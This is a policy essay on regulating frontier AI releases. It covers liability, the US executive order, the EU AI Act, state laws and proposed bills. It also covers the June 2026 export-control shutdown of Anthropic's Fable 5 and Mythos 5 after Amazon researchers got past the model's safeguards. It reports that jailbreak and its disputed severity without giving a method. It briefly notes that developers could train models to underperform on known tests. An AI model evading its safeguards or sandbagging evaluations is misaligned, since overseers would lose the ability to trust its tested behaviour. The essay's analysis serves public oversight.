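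However, the consequences of a release also depend on who runs the affected software, how quickly they can repair it and what stops working if they can't. Grid operators, hospitals and finance ministries know more about this than an AI developer does. Companies can also share what they know about the model, as Anthropic did when it let the UK's AISI run its own tests. The objection is a good reason to involve companies and pay for competent testers. It is also a reason not to give a weak agency the power to block releases, because officials who can't interpret test results may approve everything or block whatever sounds frightening.

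### Are liability and reputation enough?

Companies have their own reasons to be careful. Courts can make them pay for damage, and a company whose model helped bring down a power grid would lose customers. In Commey's terms, liability raises the share of the harm that the company bears. For small harms that victims can trace to a particular model, this may be enough.

Liability works badly for rare disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a company worth $100 billion can expect to lose at most $1 billion. Victims may also struggle to show which model the attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. Ball, who fears heavy regulation more than most people in this debate, accepts that markets and liability often handle catastrophic risks poorly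 and that such risks often call for deliberate regulation.

Reputation works only if outsiders can find out what a company did. Lie and Schneier complained in April that Anthropic had published a "highlight reel". The company had reported that reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time in a sample of 198, but not how often the model raised false alarms. The confirmation rates that Anthropic published in May partly answered this complaint, but customers still had to rely on the company to publish them.

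### Governments that want flaws left open

Ball raises a harder objection to public control. Companies that maintain software nearly always want to fix its flaws. Governments want to protect their own systems too, but they also spy on other countries' computers and sometimes attack them, and a flaw is useful for this only until the software's maker fixes it. Ball therefore calls governments the only "wholly legitimate" actors with an incentive to find flaws, hide them and exploit them. Fear of Mythos could lead to state control of such models, even though governments can gain from insecure software.

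The United States handles this conflict of interest through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw. Some people think it discloses too much. Fortune (2016) reported an argument that the process put the United States at a disadvantage against its adversaries, and that governments must stockpile flaws as encryption spreads.

Governments can harm outsiders just as companies can, for example when the hacking tools they stockpile leak. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency. The commentator Bovell recounts that criminals were using them within weeks. North Korea was later named as the source of WannaCry, an attack that relied on the leak and disrupted British hospitals. Patients there had no say in what an American agency kept secret.

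Better models increase the conflict of interest. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, published a prediction that tools like Mythos will find and close flaws that states have held for years, and that intelligence agencies will lose sources as a result. Ball thinks Mythos may even help companies such as Microsoft find flaws that the US government knew about but did not disclose. He would gladly accept that loss for the sake of safer software, but an intelligence agency might not.

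By May the US government already had some informal control. According to Ball, Anthropic seems to have asked the White House for permission to give Mythos to somewhat more infrastructure providers, and the White House refused, without a formal process or any particular legal authority. Meanwhile, Nolan reported that the White House budget office had been preparing to let federal departments, including Defense, use a version of the model. This fits Ball's theory but doesn't prove it. Officials may simply have feared that more users would mean more leaks, and Anthropic did add about 150 organisations in June.

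Ball wants the state to have a public and clearly limited role, rather than leaving companies to decide alone. He thinks models like Mythos should not go on general release as soon as training ends. Private organisations, licensed and overseen by the public, would check the companies' safety claims. His objection therefore applies more to secret control by a single government than to public authority in general. Ball discloses a link to Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on laws to authorise private oversight bodies of this kind.

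One reader replied to Ball that he had been too quick to treat every public body as a tool of the government in power, and pointed to AISI, which had tested Mythos extensively. AISI is only a partial answer, since it belongs to a government department and cannot block a release. Another reader, writing as M Raige, suggested separating four tasks: testing the model, deciding how it may be released, choosing who gets early access, and reporting flaws to those who can fix them. This would help, particularly if the testers had to report every flaw they found to the software's maker, but outsiders would still find it hard to check whether an intelligence agency had persuaded the testers to withhold one.

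A third reader reached the opposite conclusion from Ball's. Future models may help design new kinds of weapons, and this reader doubted that any state could leave such abilities in private hands. If that is right, governments will eventually take control, and it would be better to settle the limits on their power beforehand.

### From national to international authority

Harm that crosses borders does not always require an international authority. Most frontier developers are in a few countries, and competent regulators there could in principle protect everyone.

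But a national regulator answers to its own citizens and may give little weight to damage abroad, much as a company may give little weight to people who aren't its customers. When the US order took Mythos 5 offline worldwide in June, the first organisations to get it back were American. Bengio expects attackers to ignore borders, and he wants governments, especially the US government, to place clearer duties on developers so that their models don't harm other countries' infrastructure.

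The unilateralist's curse also applies to states. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone obeys national law, the country that judges a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If two countries have independent regulators that each wrongly approve a harmful release 10% of the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 19%. With five countries, it is 41%. This is a reason for countries to cooperate, but it also suggests that an agreement among the few countries with frontier developers would achieve much of what a worldwide treaty could. Bengio thinks that any meaningful response has to include China.

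An international authority could make matters worse if its members had vetoes. If five members each wrongly objected to 10% of good releases, independently of one another, they would together block 41% of them, and defenders would have no other country to turn to. A majority vote would prevent most of these errors under the same assumption of independence, but powerful states rarely let others outvote them on security.

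Ball's objection is also stronger at this level. He notes that no other country with major cyber capabilities, such as China, Russia or Iran, is known to have an equivalent of the US process for disclosing flaws. A government could use its seat to learn about flaws before their makers fixed them, or to delay a model that would expose its own stockpile of flaws. But rival governments have some reason to watch one another, since each wants the flaws the others have stockpiled to be fixed.

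These dangers come mostly from giving an international body access to unrepaired flaws and the power to block releases. They are much smaller for the measures Lie and Schneier proposed, because governments can require audits and published performance figures without giving any country a veto.

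## What can governments require before a release?

Existing law provides some of what Lie and Schneier asked for. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But EU and California law require large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, and New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027. The EU can also order a model off the market. The US federal government has a voluntary testing scheme for developers.

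| Rule | Must the developer disclose? | Must it submit to testing? | Can an authority block the release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No | No | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, mainly to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Not in advance, but it can restrict or withdraw the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
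| California's SB 53 | Yes, to the public | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, to the public | No | No | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, to the public | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | No | Civil fines |

### The US executive order

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The executive order sets out this process:

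1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security design a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold. The order gave them 60 days.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
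4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and general release, so it doesn't guarantee defenders a head start of any particular length. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer who gave the government a week would still comply.

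The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Parts of the order address problems that Project Glasswing ran into. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate their searches for flaws, check what they find and decide which fixes come first. That could spare volunteer maintainers some duplicate reports, though they would still have to repair the code.

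The choice of the NSA is harder to defend. The agency has the expertise, but it also collects software flaws for spying, which is the conflict of interest Ball warned about. Early access to a model would let it search for flaws before the companies that maintain the software could. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model, but it does not require the NSA to report the flaws it finds. The law firm Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may have trouble at home if they hand their models to an American intelligence agency. Developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because the criteria are classified.

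The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a company that doesn't participate faces no fine. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that such a company may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray thinks voluntary rules tend to become expected practice once most of an industry follows them. Ten days after the order, the government gave companies another reason to cooperate when it used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline.

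### What the August framework settled

The order left the details to a framework due by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by the deadline. The White House then decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property during government access. Outsiders could not learn who the trusted partners were or whether a foreign government could be one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

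It is also unclear which companies have joined. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a briefing on 4 August, but attending did not commit them to anything (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Their earlier dealings with the government are better evidence of who is taking part. In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment (AI Law Wiki, 2026). By late June, OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models for review, while the White House was still urging Meta to sign up (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta*). OpenAI worked closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 in July. The framework probably formalises reviews like these, so most leading US developers were already doing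 much of what it covers.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might get ideas from the tests. Those risks don't explain why the government won't name the participants or describe the procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research group, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, also criticised the hidden criteria. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A hospital or a foreign government therefore can't tell whether a model on sale passed a serious test, a brief one or none.

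Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

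The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the duties. A signatory writes a safety framework and normally sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It also has outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

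The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. These powers over releases are the strongest in any of the rules compared here, although a recall would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

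The Act's duty to report serious incidents relies on a definition written for AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than for the models inside them. Read literally, the definition could exclude some of the incidents regulators most need to hear about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that courts should read the definition in light of its purpose, and notes that the Code supports this reading.

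The EU AI Act tells developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but, as critics complain, doesn't say how much risk reduction is enough. The Code is more demanding. A signatory must decide in advance what would make each risk acceptable, tie this to measurable capabilities, leave a safety margin and go ahead only if the model meets these criteria. But each company writes its own criteria, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the Code. The AI Office can object that a company's criteria are too weak, but the Code gives it no common standard to judge them by.

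### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

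New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

These laws turn a company's safety promises into duties, so the company can no longer quietly drop a promise when a competitor catches up. They do much less to constrain a company that promises little. If Anthropic had wanted to put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, California could not have stopped it, as long as the company published the required report and its own framework allowed the release. The fines are also small compared with what a release can earn. In the invented example from Commey's model, the release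 earned $200 million, so a $1 million fine would barely affect the decision.

### Who could block a release under the new proposals?

The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, would create a federal power to block releases. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Its requirements increase with company size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. Developers with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and over $50 million in revenue would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue, would need a licensed evaluator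 to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order could cost the developer $10 million a day for each violation.

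This power would be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore limit the government as well as the companies. But it might not prevent another order like the one in June if officials gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

The definition may also be a poor fit for attacks on shared infrastructure. Suppose criminals use one flaw to break into hundreds of companies over several months, causing $10 million of damage each time. The total could pass $1 billion, but it isn't clear that a court would treat the break-ins as a single incident.

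Unlike the EU rules, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines how much risk reduction is enough. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass if its expected benefits were above $10 billion. The calculation can include harm to outsiders, which a company deciding alone might ignore. But it lets benefits to a model's customers offset a disaster that falls on other people, and it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

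The bill has practical weaknesses too. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the rules would not cover those models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would run the system.

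A rival bipartisan bill, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would give emergency power to a different department, Homeland Security. The department could order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Anthropic's position on blocking releases has shifted during the year. In June it asked Congress to require independent testing and create legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). Amodei wanted the tests to cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing lawmakers. Its damage and casualty thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic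 Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but it makes a release much harder to block.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block a model. The court would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, because the department would have to prove the risk, but the instruction to consider the harm of blocking the model could still tip a close case towards the developer.

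A court offers protection against a government that acts secretly or punishes a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had reason to want that after June. But going to court takes time, and while a few days' delay may be tolerable for a hosted model, an order that comes a day late is nearly useless for open weights. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting the Secretary act first and giving the developer a quick way to challenge the order.

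Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

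Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a different approach again, a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the general pace of progress. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) says an agency could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The agency could also stop a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and following it would not protect companies from lawsuits.

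OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal hours later. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, raised only as safeguards are shown to work. But they don't specify a role for governments, and Parekh found no means of enforcement in the proposal. A competitor could ignore the limits, much as it could ignore Anthropic's decision to withhold a model.

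| Proposal | Who could block a model? | On what grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's principles | A qualified government agency | Capabilities that exceed the model's safeguards |
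| OpenAI's essay | Nobody named | Capabilities that exceed a shared limit |

None of these is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed by then. Democrats, who want stricter rules, will then control both houses, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But the president prefers light regulation and could veto a bill. Londono (2026) sees this as a reason to write a modest one in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

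### Independent assurance before deployment

An outside check before release would help even if no authority could block a model. Before Fable 5 went on sale, for example, an evaluator with full access could have confirmed or disputed Anthropic's claim that its classifiers were good enough.

The benefit of an evaluation depends on who chooses the evaluator. If a company can consult five evaluators and publish only the most favourable opinion, a dangerous model is more likely to be cleared than if only one evaluator judged it. This is the unilateralist's curse, which also applies when five developers each decide whether to release a model.

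To stop companies from shopping around for evaluators, Anthropic's June framework proposed a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October draft instead let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, require them to be independent of the AI industry and revoke their licences if models they had verified proved inadequately protected.

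The threat of losing their licence could make evaluators too cautious. Under the bill, an evaluator can keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, so it has a reason to list every weakness it can think of. But evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, because developers hire them. It is hard to predict which incentive would be stronger, and the answer may depend on whether an evaluator has one large client or many.

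A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could have taken place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and so missed all three. The FRONTIER Act would subject the largest developers to continuing assessment, and the evaluators Amodei proposes would work inside companies, much as bank examiners do. Both arrangements could catch problems before a launch, but neither would necessarily produce a published opinion on a particular model by the day it goes on sale.

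A law could require such an opinion without giving the evaluator a veto. Before general release, the developer would have to publish the opinion, with sensitive details removed, and explain any decision to go ahead against the evaluator's advice. This would take some time, and good evaluators are scarce, but it would give regulators something specific to act on and a hospital or a foreign government a reason to delay using the model.

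## What happened when one government ordered a model withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline, three days after their launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) points out that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. No statute set out a procedure for doing so, and the executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. The department instead used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. It lifted them 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened a safeguard and made several promises.

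### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The two sides also quarrelled over who could use Mythos abroad. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get access, many of them overseas. The company then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

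Anthropic told the government several times that it would launch Fable 5 on 9 June and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models. Jassy had first mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else. The Financial Times, however, reported that he had raised broader worries about frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted officials that Thursday evening or the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency concluded that users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, as WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still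 at Odds With the White House* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline.

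| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | A small group of vetted organisations |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | No customer | No customer |
| 26 June | No customer | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Any customer | The same US organisations, while talks continued about others |

### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

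US export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for Americans too.

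Lutnick seems to have intended the withdrawal. When Amodei told him the company would have to withdraw the model, Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a letter that covered every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

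The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. That rule doesn't obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Canada. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. But it isn't clear that using a hosted model is an export, because the customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never gets the weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under them, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it clearly.

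The government could reply that hosted access makes distillation possible, or that some answers, such as attack code, are themselves controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the second argument reasonable enough to call the legal framework plausible, though he doubted that it covered all foreign use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

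### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's tests of other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

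Anthropic also said that bypassing Fable 5's classifiers is not necessarily dangerous, because they block many harmless requests as a precaution and a bypass may unlock only those. It said Amazon's finding was such a case and involved routine defensive work.

Officials described something much worse. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Officials also believed the bypass unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

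Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the report fell far short of justifying the order. She wrote that it showed a model doing useful defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Still, Anthropic chose her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

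More than 80 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. They had not seen the report, so the letter is weaker evidence about the bypass than about what other models can do. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, he agreed that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, but said he had seen no evidence that Amazon got Fable 5 to do anything that models already on sale could not.

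These replies concern what the researchers did with the bypass, but officials had to worry about what an attacker might do with it. A safeguard that fails on an easy problem might also fail on a hard one that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Mowshowitz suggested testing this on real, unrepaired code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and the bypass, while others tried with the weaker models. If the Fable user did no better, the bypass would add little.

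Anthropic's published account doesn't describe a test like this, though the company says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so their agreement is awkward for the government's case, but the public has only Anthropic's word for what CAISI concluded.

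### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. One difficulty was that officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A British engineer at an American company on the list could now use the model, but a British hospital could not. By then the government was vetting organisations, much as Anthropic had in April, and nationality mattered less.

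Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick required the company to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

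Anthropic set out its own commitments in more detail:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- **Information sharing.** The company will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the new safeguards. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
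- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will help the government and other developers write a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was also drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Some of the commitments continue work it was already doing with the government. It had strong reasons to accept the rest, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the threat of another shutdown could have been an obstacle to the sale. Anthropic promised access and information only to the US government, though it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

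### Was the government right to act?

Officials had reasonable grounds for acting quickly. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and the NSA agreed that the safeguards could fail. Apart from those safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5. Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had said it lacked the safeguards for a general release.

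Nobody could establish within a day how far the bypass went. A needless suspension would deprive customers of a product they had used for three days. If officials waited and the threat was real, attackers could keep any exploits they obtained in the meantime. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes the government's case as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Officials also say that they asked Anthropic to act before they used the law. Just Security points out that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have nothing to use except private, one-off orders.

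Some fierce critics of the order accept part of this. Mowshowitz thinks there was no real jailbreak, but he also thinks the White House needs to be able to take a model offline in an emergency and that Anthropic should have complied when asked. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, called the shutdown reckless but was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the process and the evidence.

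The case for acting quickly supports a short suspension of Fable 5, but it is a much weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cyber safeguards lifted. A way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those users no new capabilities, and the shutdown interrupted their work on critical software. Fear of Chinese access would explain the decision better, and Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that it played a part. But the evidence for this motive comes from anonymous sources, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions, and Anthropic had already cut off the telecommunications company that officials complained about.

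The government's case also weakened once Anthropic had shown that other models could do the same work. Officials then needed evidence that the bypass led to something more dangerous, but they published none while the controls lasted.

### Speed, reasons and appeal

The government took about a day to go from Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown, fast enough for most emergencies involving a hosted model. Reversing the decision took more than two weeks. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last even longer, but the developer could demand a quick hearing.

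Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule applies and what it must repair. Anthropic had no written standard to meet, so it had to negotiate. Officials told Fox Business that they had described the launch to Anthropic as the first test of the June executive order, but the tests and procedures under that order were not due until August. R Street, a free-market think tank, complained that the government had imposed the preclearance that the executive order disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary scheme.

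The public learned the wording of the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. The letter contained no technical finding. Officials had good reason to keep the bypass secret, since a description could have helped attackers, but they could still have stated what level of ability worried them, whether Fable 5 had reached it and what Anthropic had to change. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, observed that the company and Sacks gave incompatible accounts and that nothing on the public record showed which was true. An independent reviewer with access to the report could have settled much of this within days.

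Anthropic could have gone to court, but it chose to negotiate. Mowshowitz thought it would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but getting that far would be difficult, and a lawsuit might end any chance of a settlement. A customer, the US legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls a week later. A right of appeal is of little use to a company that fears retaliation or can't wait for a ruling, so a review that starts automatically would protect it better.

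### Allied users and other companies

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The British prime minister reportedly asked for an exemption and was refused. A US official called exempting even a close ally "completely illogical". The order also shut out the UK's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and could have helped check the repair.

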